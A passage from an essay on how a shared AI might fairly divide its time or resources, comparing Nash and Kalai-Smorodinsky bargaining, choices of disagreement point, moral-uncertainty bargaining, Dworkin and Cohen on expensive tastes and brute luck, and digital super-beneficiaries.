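The designers of a shared AI can't look up what would happen without an agreement, because that depends partly on what they build. The next table shows how many of the original ten hours Mira gets from different starting points when she has diminishing returns and Tom doesn't.

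| What happens without a deal | Mira's hours, Nash | Mira's hours, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 3.33 | 3.82 |
| A coin toss gives one of them the whole day | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| Both use older systems worth two hours | 4.71 | 4.75 |
| Each gets half of the AI's time | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Only Mira has an older system | 5.56 | 5.62 |

Changing the starting point can move more than two hours from one person to the other, while changing the formula never moves more than half an hour. Starting from each person's worst outcome gives the same result as starting from nothing, because the worst outcome for either Mira or Tom is that the other gets the whole day.

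Starting from the status quo favours people who are already content, even though it may seem neutral. Suppose a proposed deal would raise Mira's utility by 0.05 and Tom's by 0.5. Moving 0.01 from Tom to Mira increases her gain by a fifth and reduces his by only a fiftieth, so the product of their gains rises. The Nash solution maximises that product, which here means giving them equal gains. If Mira starts with 0.8 of a day's worth of utility and Tom starts with nothing, she ends up with 0.9 and he ends up with 0.1.

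Even one person among eight billion can block every deal if they like the default best, since any change would make them worse off. Anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, would have this power if the default were that humanity has no future, and anyone fully satisfied with how things are would have it if the default were more of the same.

An AI could avoid the veto by excluding the holdout, or by choosing the best compromise even if it leaves a few people worse off than the default. But some people would then have no reason of their own to take part, as the main advocate of deep democracy concedes.

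In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) argues that giving everyone a say hedges against a mistaken moral theory taking control and destroying all value. How well it does so depends partly on the default. An example from the debate that followed has two groups, one that cares about suffering everywhere and one that cares mainly about its own surroundings. Each pair of numbers gives the first group's gain and then the second's.

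| Starting point | Option A | Product for A | Option B | Product for B | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 10) | 20 | (4, 6) | 24 | B |
| Worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | 120,024 | (10,004, 8) | 80,032 | A |

The groups' preferences are the same in both rows. Option B doubles the first group's gain when gains are measured from the status quo. When they are measured from the worst outcome, the first group has already gained 10,002 because universal suffering didn't happen, so two more points hardly count. The second group would lose a third of its gain by moving from A to B. A worst-case default therefore gives the people who care most about avoiding catastrophe the least influence over ordinary choices.

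### Moral theories as bargainers

Philosophers have compared these starting points most closely in work on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a bargain. If $p_i$ is your confidence in theory $i$, their rule picks the option $a$ that achieves

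$$\max_a \; \prod_i \left(u_i(a) - d_i\right)^{p_i}.$$

Dividing one theory into two identical versions, and your confidence between them, changes nothing, because the powers add up.

Nobody is actually negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method give satisfactory advice. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each theory, doing nothing, and a random dictator, a lottery that puts one theory in charge with a probability equal to your confidence in it. An AI's designers have some of the same freedom, although people, unlike theories, can complain about an unfair starting point.

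One of their cases shows a weakness of the worst-case default. A grant-maker has four applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do.

| Application | Value if all sentient creatures matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
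| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he finds the two views equally likely. Without the rat research, the worst values are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to fund disease eradication. Adding the rat research lowers the 10 to −50, and the Nash solution becomes cash for poor communities. Neither view favours the rat research, yet its inclusion changes which project wins. If the bargainers were people, someone who wanted the cash transfers would have a reason to propose a horrible option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst values only among efficient options, which restores the original choice.

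They also derive a condition under which a theory that you think very unlikely completely determines the outcome. The same mathematics applies to people. Suppose 99 people score plan A at 101, plan B at 100 and the fallback at 0, while one person scores plan B at 1 and both plan A and the fallback at 0. The Nash solution is plan B. Switching to a lottery with a 1% chance of plan A and a 99% chance of plan B would increase each of the 99 people's gains by only 0.01% and reduce the other person's gain by 1%. Because the majority would lose so much under the fallback, its preference for plan A over plan B has little effect on the result.

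As with wild animals and hedonium, the result also depends on whether the parties settle several issues together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She thinks utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

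If Jenny treats the choices separately, and each theory's fallback is its worst outcome, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, this is worth 0 on average to both theories. If she treats them as a single choice, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see it as a problem that the solution depends on how the choices are grouped, because any boundary around a decision seems arbitrary and nobody can plan everything at once.

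Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, answer that a decision should cover every plan the person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both matters together. Under this principle, an AI that can plan further ahead than a person would bargain over more at once.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a rival approach that adds up how strongly each theory supports an option, weighted by your confidence in the theory. That approach needs a common scale for comparing theories, while the Nash solution doesn't. They also disliked that Nash bargaining treats splitting a donation between two charities as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder verdict from the 2024 published version of the paper, that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior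 nor clearly inferior.

### Equal shares as the fallback

A division of resources can also be the starting point for a bargain. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Lloyd models each theory as the owner of a share of the budget equal to her confidence in it, and lets the owners trade. Neither would gain from trading here, so the money stays split 60/40, which Lloyd thinks is appropriate.

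If both theories value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash solution also gives a 60/40 split, whether bargaining starts from a random dictator or from the worst case. But suppose the health theory is averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of the fraction that goes to health. Health then gets only about half the money if bargaining starts from a random dictator, and about 43% if it starts from the worst case. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect its share. Starting from ownership removes this effect here, because there are no gains left to bargain over.

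When the owners can gain from trade, Lloyd tentatively uses a different rule from Nash's. He considers only efficient deals that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. He measures each party's satisfaction with a deal by the fraction of those deals that the party likes no better than that one, and chooses the deal that is best for the least satisfied party. This works even for theories that treat gambles in ways no utility function can represent. But when a resource is divisible, the result depends on the units used to measure it, so Lloyd has to assume that some units, such as hours, are privileged over others, such as hours squared.

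Kaczmarek and colleagues combine fair shares of resources with the Nash solution. In their example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that says creating people is wrong. If each theory controlled half of her savings, one half would go to a fertility programme and the other to contraception, and the two would cancel out, leaving both theories at 0. Spending everything on bed nets against malaria is worth 3 to each theory, compared with 10 for spending it all on that theory's favourite. The Nash solution puts all the money into bed nets.

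Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, an informal forerunner of this approach, notes that a party with £1,000 may refuse to compromise with an opponent who has £1, because it can outspend them. That refusal rules out pooling all the money, but both would still gain from a smaller deal in which each moves £1 to a cause they both like, since those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

Some decisions have no resource to divide. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery for the right to decide, in which each theory's chance of winning equals your confidence in it, and letting the theories make deals before the draw. In one case, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and you can fully block only one shaft. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin to choose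 which shaft to block scores 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft saves some animals of each kind, which Kaczmarek and colleagues score at 16 and 8, so it ranks above the coin toss on both theories.

When no deal is possible, the lottery goes ahead. If you are 10% confident in a theory that tells you to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, you would have a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to take whichever action the lottery makes most likely. In a group of people with equal chances, the largest faction would then always win when there is no deal.

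The research group Rethink Priorities has tried several of these methods in its Moral Parliament Tool, where delegates for different worldviews decide how to allocate money among charitable projects. The group first set the default so that each worldview spent its own share of the budget. The delegates often found no compromise, because most worldviews had a project that suited them well, and everyone preferred the default to any change. With a neutral zero as the default, the delegates reached compromises, but many would have preferred their own share. In one example about helping animals, though, worldviews that started from equal representation agreed to move money from fish to three other uses.

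If Mira and Tom each do best with their own five hours, they have nothing to negotiate, so failing to find a compromise isn't necessarily a fault. But it shows how much the fairness of the result depends on the resource standard when equal division is the fallback. That standard determines the whole result when people's projects don't affect one another. When cooperation produces gains, the bargaining formula only decides how to share them, sometimes differently from a market, as when Jones got 9 grapefruits instead of 12. People's attitudes to risk can then affect the result again, but nobody can end up worse off than they would be using their own share.

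Equal shares alone don't remove threats, because an owner could threaten to use a share in a way that others hate. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* asks whether worldviews should be allowed to extort one another and, if not, how to rule it out formally. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the fallback as what each theory recommends doing with its own share, which excludes anything done only to gain leverage. With people, the AI would have to find out what they sincerely want. If Tom says he will spend his five hours broadcasting trumpet music at Mira's house, the AI needs to know whether he likes trumpet music or wants her to pay him to stop.

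### People with nothing to bargain with

Some people object that an equal fallback gives a share even to people who contribute nothing. In an ordinary negotiation, someone who controls nothing that the others need can't hold out for more. If such people get shares anyway, one critic asks, what would stop him from demanding extra shares for his pet rock, his dead grandparents and his imaginary friends? He adds that the division shouldn't change if he describes himself as 37 trillion cells that each want a share.

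On the opposing view, a rule that gives nothing to people who contribute nothing already takes a side in a moral dispute, so people who reject the rule have no reason to accept the result. Even a party strong enough to take everything might object to dividing things by strength. For example, aliens who could easily defeat us but cared about self-determination for every sentient being would value an asteroid less if they won it by force than if they won it by fair agreement.

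Contribution is a poor test of who should get an equal share, though the critic is right that equal shares need a list of who counts. A rock can be left off the list because it has no preferences for an AI to satisfy. An infant or a severely ill person may contribute nothing and still have a great deal at stake. Contribution is more relevant to dividing what people produce together than to dividing land, energy or matter that nobody made. And if AI does nearly all the work, hardly anyone will contribute except by owning the machines, so sharing by contribution would give almost everything to the owners.

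Powerful people may also have a selfish reason to protect those without leverage, because they could lose their own leverage once AI outperforms everyone. This reason is weaker for anyone who expects to lock their own values into the AI before then.

People could try to settle the dispute by bargaining over which rule to use. They could probably agree to reject any rule that everyone likes less than some other rule. To choose among the rest, they would first have to agree on what happens if the bargaining fails.

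## Should people whose values are costly to satisfy get more?

An equal share goes further for some people than for others because some people's wants take more resources to satisfy. In the first part of *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one wants to do good in politics, one sculpts in costly materials, and one is a poet who needs little. To make them equally well off, he has to leave them different amounts. Dworkin expects most people to accept a larger share for the blind child but not for the playboy. He thinks the politician and the sculptor have a stronger case than the playboy but a weaker one than the blind child.

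The father would be following equality of welfare, the view that people should end up equally well off or equally satisfied. One of Dworkin's main objections is that this view gives more to people with expensive tastes, preferences that take more resources than usual to satisfy to a given degree.

### Louis and Jude

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, discusses two of Dworkin's examples. Louis deliberately trains himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret. On an ordinary income he is now less satisfied than other people, so equality of welfare requires them to pay for his new tastes. Jude starts with such modest wants that a small income makes him as satisfied as anyone else. Then he reads Hemingway and wants to watch bullfights. He now needs more money than before, but still less than most people.

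The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar case in 1973, in a discussion of Rawls. Rawls compared people by their primary goods, such as income and rights, which are useful whatever a person's plans. Arrow asked whether someone content with water and soy flour is no better off than someone on the same income who is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs. Rawls replied in 1982 that citizens help to form their own preferences. On his view, a person with costly tastes could have chosen otherwise, so others may leave him to bear the consequences of his lack of foresight or self-discipline.

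The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued in 1975 that wanting something badly doesn't by itself give you a strong claim to other people's help. A man may be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but he has a weaker claim to others' help with the monument than with getting enough to eat.

People can also come to need more because of how others raised them. *Sovereign Virtue*, Prospect's review of Dworkin's later book, mentions the economist Amartya Sen's point that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do, so it takes more resources to make them equally satisfied. Equality of welfare would then add to an advantage men already have.

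Another of Dworkin's examples concerns Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, similar health and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks any busy, ordinary life is worth a great deal. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, has a much higher standard, so she rates her life far lower than Jack rates his. Dworkin sees no reason to take resources from Jack so that Jill can rate her life slightly higher, since they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable. An AI that equalised people's own ratings of their lives would make this transfer.

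He concludes that a shortfall should count only if the person can reasonably regret it. Nobody can reasonably regret having no more than a fair share. But then we must define a fair share before we can measure anyone's shortfall, and equality of welfare was supposed to be that definition. Cohen replies that fair shares could be those that give everyone an equal opportunity for welfare. On that view Louis gets nothing extra, because he had the same opportunity as everyone else and chose a costlier life.

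Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, argues that the objection about expensive tastes is circular. A taste is expensive only in terms of resources, and someone who cares about equal welfare has no reason to mind if one person uses more of them. But the objection also works in terms of welfare. Suppose Louis and a neighbour split ten hours of an AI's time equally and each gets one unit of satisfaction per hour, so they have five units each. If Louis then trains himself to need ten hours for each unit, equality of welfare gives him 9.1 hours and his neighbour 0.9. Both end up with 0.9 units, so Louis's decision has reduced his neighbour's satisfaction by about four-fifths.

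### Which rules reward an expensive taste?

The example of Mira and Tom shows which rules this affects. Suppose Tom needs ten hours of the AI's time to be as satisfied as Mira is after one. Each person's satisfaction is proportional to the hours they get, and neither gets anything without an agreement.

| Rule | Tom's hours | Mira's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Largest total satisfaction (utilitarian) | 0 | 10 |
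| Equal division | 5 | 5 |
| Nash | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5 | 5 |

Under equal welfare, Tom gets 10/11 of the day. The utilitarian rule favors Mira, because each hour produces ten times as much satisfaction if it goes to her. Equal division does not depend on satisfaction.

The two bargaining rules use people's utilities, but both are scale-invariant, so dividing all of Tom's utilities by ten doesn't change anyone's share of the hours. Louis therefore can't get more hours under either rule by training himself to enjoy every hour less, though he could under the equal-gains solution, which gives Tom 9.1 hours.

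For some demanding tastes, a small amount of the AI's time is no use at all. Suppose Tom's opera takes eight hours of the AI's time in a single day, and anything less is worthless to him. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution gives him a 62.5% chance of the eight hours, which is five hours on average. Equal owners could arrange much the same thing by trading hours across days, so that Tom gets his opera on five days out of every eight. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives him only a 56% chance, or 4.4 hours on average, because he can never use more than eight hours while Mira can use all ten.

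### When one person wants little

Bargaining does favour people whose wants are larger in another sense, which is that they take more hours to satisfy. Suppose two hours satisfy Mira completely, while Tom's satisfaction keeps rising with every hour he gets.

The Nash solution maximises $m(10-m)$, where $m$ is the number of hours Mira gets, up to the two she can use. This product is still rising at two hours, so she gets two and Tom gets eight. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could use, so $m/2 = (10-m)/10$ and Mira gets 1.67 hours. Equal division gives her five hours, three more than she can use. The next table shows what happens as her wants grow.

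| Most hours Mira can use | Equal division | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (3 to spare) | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 (1 to spare) | 4 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Jude's story resembles the move from the first row to the second. Under equal division, he can pay for his bullfights out of his own surplus. Under the Nash solution, someone else gives up two hours when his wants double. Cohen thinks a believer in equal opportunity for welfare would have to keep Jude poor, since he chose his new taste. A believer in equal resources would give him the same income as everyone else. Cohen favours a position in between, where Jude gets enough to travel to Spain but accepts a bit less than a normal income because he gets so much out of what he has. In this example the Nash solution comes fairly close to that, because it gives Mira what she can use, up to half the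 day.

It isn't clear that Mira has a complaint if she gets two hours. She has everything she wants from the system, and leaving three hours idle would help nobody. The division also passes the envy test, since Tom's eight hours would be worth no more to her than her own two. She has a better case for complaint under Kalai-Smorodinsky, because she gets a third of an hour less than she wants while Tom gets more than eight hours, and she would prefer his share to hers.

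She would object that Nash bargaining gives Tom the spare hours without giving her anything in return, whereas if she owned half the day, she could sell them. But a buyer would have to offer her something she wants, and if she wants something more, then two hours of the AI's time don't satisfy all her wants. The AI would take this into account only if it bargained over everything the two of them care about, not just its own time.

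Equal budgets don't protect Mira either if the AI holds an auction like Dworkin's. Suppose she and Tom each get 100 shells. Tom bids all of his for eight hours, at 12.5 shells an hour. Mira pays 25 for two hours, and her other 75 are worthless once the auction ends. The result is similar if bargaining starts from five hours each. No deal can make Mira better off, so the product of their gains is always zero, and her three spare hours go to Tom on grounds of efficiency alone. To get something in return for them, she needs to own them and be free to keep them.

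Keeping an unused share matters because people's wants change. If the AI divides only tomorrow's ten hours, Mira can ask for more the day after. But if it divides galaxies permanently, she may discover a use for her share after Tom has filled it with opera houses. Keeping large shares in reserve, however, would leave Tom without them in the meantime.

### Is an expensive taste bad luck?

Cohen agrees that other people shouldn't pay for Louis's dinners, but he thinks Dworkin gives the wrong reason. In his view, egalitarians should remove disadvantages that people couldn't help, including some expensive tastes. He calls this equal access to advantage, where advantage includes both resources and welfare. Louis shouldn't be compensated because he chose his taste, but someone who feels the cold badly and needs extra fuel to be comfortable should be, because they didn't choose that need.

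In Cohen's main example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing, but at current prices only Fred can afford his hobby. Paul could go fishing as easily as Fred, so neither has a better bundle of resources. But Paul hates fishing and can't help it. Cohen would subsidise photography for him, the way public leisure centres already help people.

He points out that Paul may be unlucky in the price as well as in the taste. Fishing gear might be cheap only because so many people fish. Suppose designing either a rod or a camera costs 10,000 shells, and making each one costs another 10. A thousand anglers can cover the cost by paying 20 shells each, but ten photographers would have to pay 1,010 each. Paul's camera would become affordable if more people shared his interest, but he doesn't control how many do. On Dworkin's island, popularity instead made beach land more expensive, but the castaways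 couldn't control that either.

Cohen accuses Dworkin of inconsistency, finding it absurd to correct for this kind of luck in work but not in leisure. Dworkin thinks that Claude, who farms badly, has a claim to redress, partly because other people's wants give the more talented Adrian the chance of satisfying work. But if other people's wants also made Adrian's hobby cheap and Claude's expensive, Dworkin would not compensate Claude for that difference.

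Dworkin's best reply is about opportunity cost. Ten cameras use up 10,100 shells' worth of labour and materials that others could have used, however blameless Paul is. But this doesn't show that Paul should bear the cost, because a wheelchair also uses up labour and materials. Reich (2014) also argues in *Equality of Resources* that prices in a working economy will depart from the perfectly competitive prices Dworkin relies on. So even someone who accepts Dworkin's principle can't assume that the price in a shop is the real cost.

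Dworkin also has an answer that doesn't depend on prices. He counts people's tastes and ambitions as part of who they are, and their physical and mental powers as part of their circumstances. People usually identify with their tastes, so they can't treat those tastes as handicaps. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he would cover through hypothetical insurance.

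Cohen replies that someone can be glad of a taste and still regret what it costs. A lover of Alban Berg's music wouldn't choose to stop liking it, but he would choose cheaper tickets. He values the music for reasons unrelated to its price. Cohen also doubts that a person's wish to be rid of a craving is what justifies helping them. Some addicts never reflect enough to form that wish, and it would be unfair to help only the reflective ones. He thinks Dworkin would probably be less sympathetic to someone who had developed a hated craving despite a teacher's warning, which suggests that choice is the real issue.

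In his 2000 book *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin answered that it would be bizarre to ask for compensation for the bad luck of having decided that Mozart is more interesting than hip-hop. In his 2004 essay *Expensive Taste Rides Again*, Cohen repeated that the bad luck is the price of satisfying the taste. As Knight explains in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), Cohen had previously held that people can never claim compensation for disadvantages they chose, but he now made an exception for tastes that rest on a judgement about what is valuable. On this revised view, someone who learns to love opera because they think it is a great art doesn't lose their claim just because they took lessons.

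This makes Louis's claim much harder to reject, since he may sincerely think that a refined palate is worth having. Cohen's view is then close to the equality of welfare that Louis was supposed to refute. It would also be difficult for an AI to apply, because the AI would have to find out where each person's tastes came from and whether they rest on judgement or habit. Cohen accepts that choice comes in degrees, so the more a person knew about the likely cost, the weaker their complaint. Even so, people would have an incentive to describe their tastes as considered judgements.

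### Costly convictions

Wine and cameras are poor examples of much of what people will ask of a powerful AI. A woman might be convinced that nobody should let wild animals suffer, on any planet. Carrying out her wishes might take a thousand times as many resources as giving her neighbour a comfortable life.

Rawls's point about foresight and self-discipline applies only weakly to her. She didn't adopt her conviction as a luxury, and we wouldn't want people to choose their moral beliefs by how many resources they take to satisfy. Cohen similarly observes that a believer raised in a faith no more chooses to keep it than he chooses to believe that the world is round.

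Dworkin's point about identification is strongest here, because she thinks her conviction is correct and would be insulted by an offer to cure her of it. But Cohen's reply still works, because she would be delighted if preventing the suffering turned out to take few resources.

Scanlon raises a harder case for Cohen, about someone whose religion makes him feel guilty. Compensating him seems odd, since he believes he ought to feel guilty. Cohen responds by limiting his principle to disadvantages that people didn't choose and would choose not to suffer. This excludes the believer's guilt, but a poor believer who needs the fare for a pilgrimage can still claim help. So can the man with the monument, unless his religion requires him to build it because it is expensive.

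The woman who cares about animals passes this test, but compensation doesn't seem to address her concern. She wants the AI to help the animals, not to make up for her disappointment, and giving her a larger house wouldn't help them. If she is right about the animals, they have a claim of their own, whose strength doesn't depend on how much she minds, but if she is wrong, her sincerity isn't a good reason to spend other people's resources. Scanlon would judge the claim by the importance of what she wants, so an AI that followed him would need its own view of how much animals matter. Giving everyone an equal share avoids that judgement, but it also means that people whose moral projects need few resources can complete them while she barely starts hers.

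Some proposals would have the AI act on extrapolated values, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody can blame Mira for not foreseeing what an AI would conclude she values. She also doesn't identify with those values yet, so Dworkin's answer would apply only once she had understood and accepted them. This makes Cohen's case for helping her stronger than it was for Louis. But helping her would take as much from Tom as if she had always held those values.

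Extrapolation would also affect the size of people's shares under bargaining. Suppose Mira wants two hours today, but the AI predicts that on reflection she would value every hour it could give her. Her share then rises from two hours to five under Nash, and from 1.67 to five under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Under equal division she gets five hours either way. So if the AI bargains on people's behalf, whoever decides how it extrapolates also partly decides how much each person gets. A method that tended to predict unlimited wants for some people and modest ones for others would favour the first group.

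### Minds that gain more from everything

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. This is the reverse of having expensive tastes, and every human has expensive tastes compared with such a being. A digital mind might be a super-beneficiary because it runs on very little energy, thinks thousands of times faster than we do, or feels pleasures more intense than any human's.

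Suppose a human and a digital mind divide some resource, and each unit does a thousand times as much good for the digital mind as for the human. Equalizing welfare would give the human 99.9% of it. A utilitarian would give it all to the digital mind. Equal division, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky would give them half each, for the same reason they gave Tom half the day.

But humans may not want half of everything. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, this would be 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that from an ordinary human point of view, it might be over 90% as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

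We can apply the rules to this case by treating humanity and the digital minds as two parties that get nothing without a deal. Suppose humans have a utility of 0.9 once they own 0.01% of resources, and their utility then rises steadily to 1 as their share approaches 100%. The digital minds' utility equals their share of resources.

| Rule | Humans' share | Humans' utility | Digital minds' utility |
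|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 9.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Nash | 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.9999 |

The Nash solution stops at 0.01%, because giving humans another 1% would raise their utility by about 0.1% and lower the digital minds' by 1%. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives humans about 900 times as much, although this makes them only 1% better off by their own measure. In the earlier example, Kalai-Smorodinsky was the harsher rule for the party with modest wants. Here it is the more generous one, because humans always want at least a little more, and the rule keeps giving them resources until both parties have the same fraction of the maximum utility each could get. Equal division leaves humans with a vast share that they hardly need. They could sell most of it to the digital minds or give it away, but they wouldn't have to.

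In the table, all the digital minds count as one party. If each mind counted separately, their combined share would depend heavily on their number but still not on their capacity for pleasure. With a trillion digital minds and eight billion humans, equal shares per head would leave humans with 0.8% of everything. A mind with as much experience as a thousand ordinary ones would get only one share unless it split itself up.

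## What is owed to people who are badly placed through luck?

Most people would let the father in Dworkin's example leave extra money to his blind child, but the island auction provides no basis for that extra money. A blind castaway gets the same 100 shells as everyone else and pays the same price for a plot, but she may have to hire a guide before she can use it. People whose skills nobody will pay for have a similar problem. In an example from Pomona College notes, philosophers with astigmatism and allergies start with the same land as healthy economists and come to envy what the economists earn.

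Dworkin counts health and talent among a person's resources, so these divisions fail his envy test. People can't transfer eyesight, so compensation has to come from things they can transfer, such as money. The hard part is deciding how much. If the castaways tried to pay the blind woman enough that she no longer wanted to trade places with someone sighted, they might spend everything they had without succeeding.

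### Chosen and unchosen risks

Dworkin uses "option luck" for the outcome of a deliberate gamble, in which someone accepts a risk they should have foreseen and could have declined. He calls all other luck "brute luck". A castaway who bets on a race and loses has bad option luck, and one who goes blind without warning has bad brute luck. Only bad brute luck gives people a claim to compensation.

Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, quotes Dworkin's reason for not compensating gamblers who lose. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy risk couldn't live the life they prefer. Dworkin admitted that the distinction between chosen gambles and other luck is a matter of degree, and he thought that smokers who fall ill may count as having lost a gamble.

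Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. Suppose two sighted castaways face the same chance of going blind and can buy insurance against it at the same price. One buys it and the other spends the money on a boat. If both go blind, only the first gets a payout, but the second had the same opportunity to insure.

Many people never get the chance to insure against bad luck. Some are born blind, and others can't afford the policies that rich people buy. Dworkin designed a hypothetical insurance market for them. Its buyers have equal budgets and face equal risks. They know their ambitions, their attitudes to risk and how common each misfortune is, but not which ones will happen to them.

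To put this into practice, the government works out the average policy, taxes everyone the amount of the premium and pays the benefit to everyone with the condition, as Pomona College explains. If one person in a hundred is blind and the average buyer would want a benefit of $30,000 a year, the tax is $300 each, ignoring administrative costs. A benefit of $300,000 would cost each person $3,000. Compensation stops at the point where buyers would rather spend the money on other things.

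Buyers can insure against unwanted cravings, but not against a love of opera, which they already know they have. Someone who wants a quiet family life, for example, might well buy cover against turning out to have a compulsion that would wreck it.

People may not be able to know their ambitions without knowing their abilities. A woman who wants to sing opera probably formed that ambition because she found that she could sing. Another objection is that an imaginary purchase can't turn brute luck into option luck for people who never chose a policy. But Dworkin uses the imaginary purchase to estimate what they would probably have had if they could have insured on equal terms, so he doesn't need to claim that they consented.

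### Why not share out talent itself?

Dworkin kept talents out of the auction because Adrian, the gifted farmer, would have had to spend most of his shells to control his own time. Auctioning talents would therefore make liberty an expensive taste for talented people, as Arneson (1989) points out. One reply is that Adrian deserves no special protection, since Dworkin doesn't subsidise expensive tastes. Brown answers on Dworkin's behalf that treating people with equal concern includes leaving them enough liberty to work out what makes their lives valuable. That liberty includes choosing an occupation, so protecting Adrian's choice doesn't subsidise an expensive taste.

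A badly designed insurance scheme would bring the same problem back. Suppose a castaway buys cover that guarantees a film star's income, at a fixed premium, and then turns out to have a film star's talent. She can't claim, and she can pay the premium only by working full time in films. Dworkin therefore expects people to prefer premiums that take a rising percentage of what they earn. Her premium would then fall if she became a mechanic. The equivalent in a real economy is a progressive income tax.

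He would base payouts on what people could earn, not on what they do earn. Claimants would have to show that they had looked for better-paid work, or lacked the skills for it. This keeps premiums down, because people can't claim just by working less.

Brown objects that these rules protect talented people's freedom better than everyone else's. In his example, people in the bottom 30% of earners pay a quarter of their income in premiums, the next 30% pay half, and the rest pay three-quarters. Jane and John both insure for an income at the top of the lowest band, which is just enough for a decent life. Jane has the talent to earn much more, so she can move to an easier job and still live decently. John can earn only the insured amount. If he moves to an easier job, he still pays a quarter of his income in premiums and gets no payout, because he could have earned more, so he drops below a decent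 standard of living.

Brown thinks many people would pay more for a policy that covers any drop in earnings. They might want a more interesting job or time for charity work, and they would not have to prove to an official that they lack talent, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls "shameful revelation". When Brown put his examples to Dworkin in 2001, Dworkin replied that if people would prefer such a policy, equality of resources requires it.

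### Roemer's objection

The economist John Roemer argued that basing justice on the insurance people would buy could leave disabled people worse off than an equal split would, because people might choose that outcome. In *Equality of Talent* (1985), he went further and claimed that the only coherent version of equal resources implies equal welfare.

Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of Opportunity*, describe two people, Andrea and Bob. Andrea's utility is the square root of her wealth. Bob's constitution turns wealth into well-being at half her rate. The insurance buyers have an even chance of becoming Andrea or Bob, and each claim they can buy pays out in only one of those cases.

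Suppose there are 100 units of wealth in total. A buyer assigns $x$ units to the case of being able and the remaining $100-x$ to the case of being disabled. To do as well as possible on average, the buyer maximises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{100-x}.$$

At the best choice, one more unit would add the same utility in either case, which means that

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{100-x}}.$$

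So $\sqrt{x}$ is twice $\sqrt{100-x}$, and the able person gets four times as much as the disabled person, 80 units against 20.

| Able person's units | Disabled person's units | Able person's utility | Disabled person's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 5.59 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 5.30 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The division in the last row makes Andrea and Bob equally well off. The insurance policy instead makes Bob worse off because he has the disability. If each had started with 50 units, he would have to give Andrea 30. Roemer and Trannoy say that many egalitarians would find such results perverse.

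Now suppose that disability leaves Bob's capacity for well-being intact but costs him 40 units, for instance for equipment and care. His utility is then the square root of whatever he has left. The buyer maximises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{60-x},$$

which gives $x = 30$. Andrea gets 30 units and Bob gets 70, so each has 30 to live on after Bob pays his costs.

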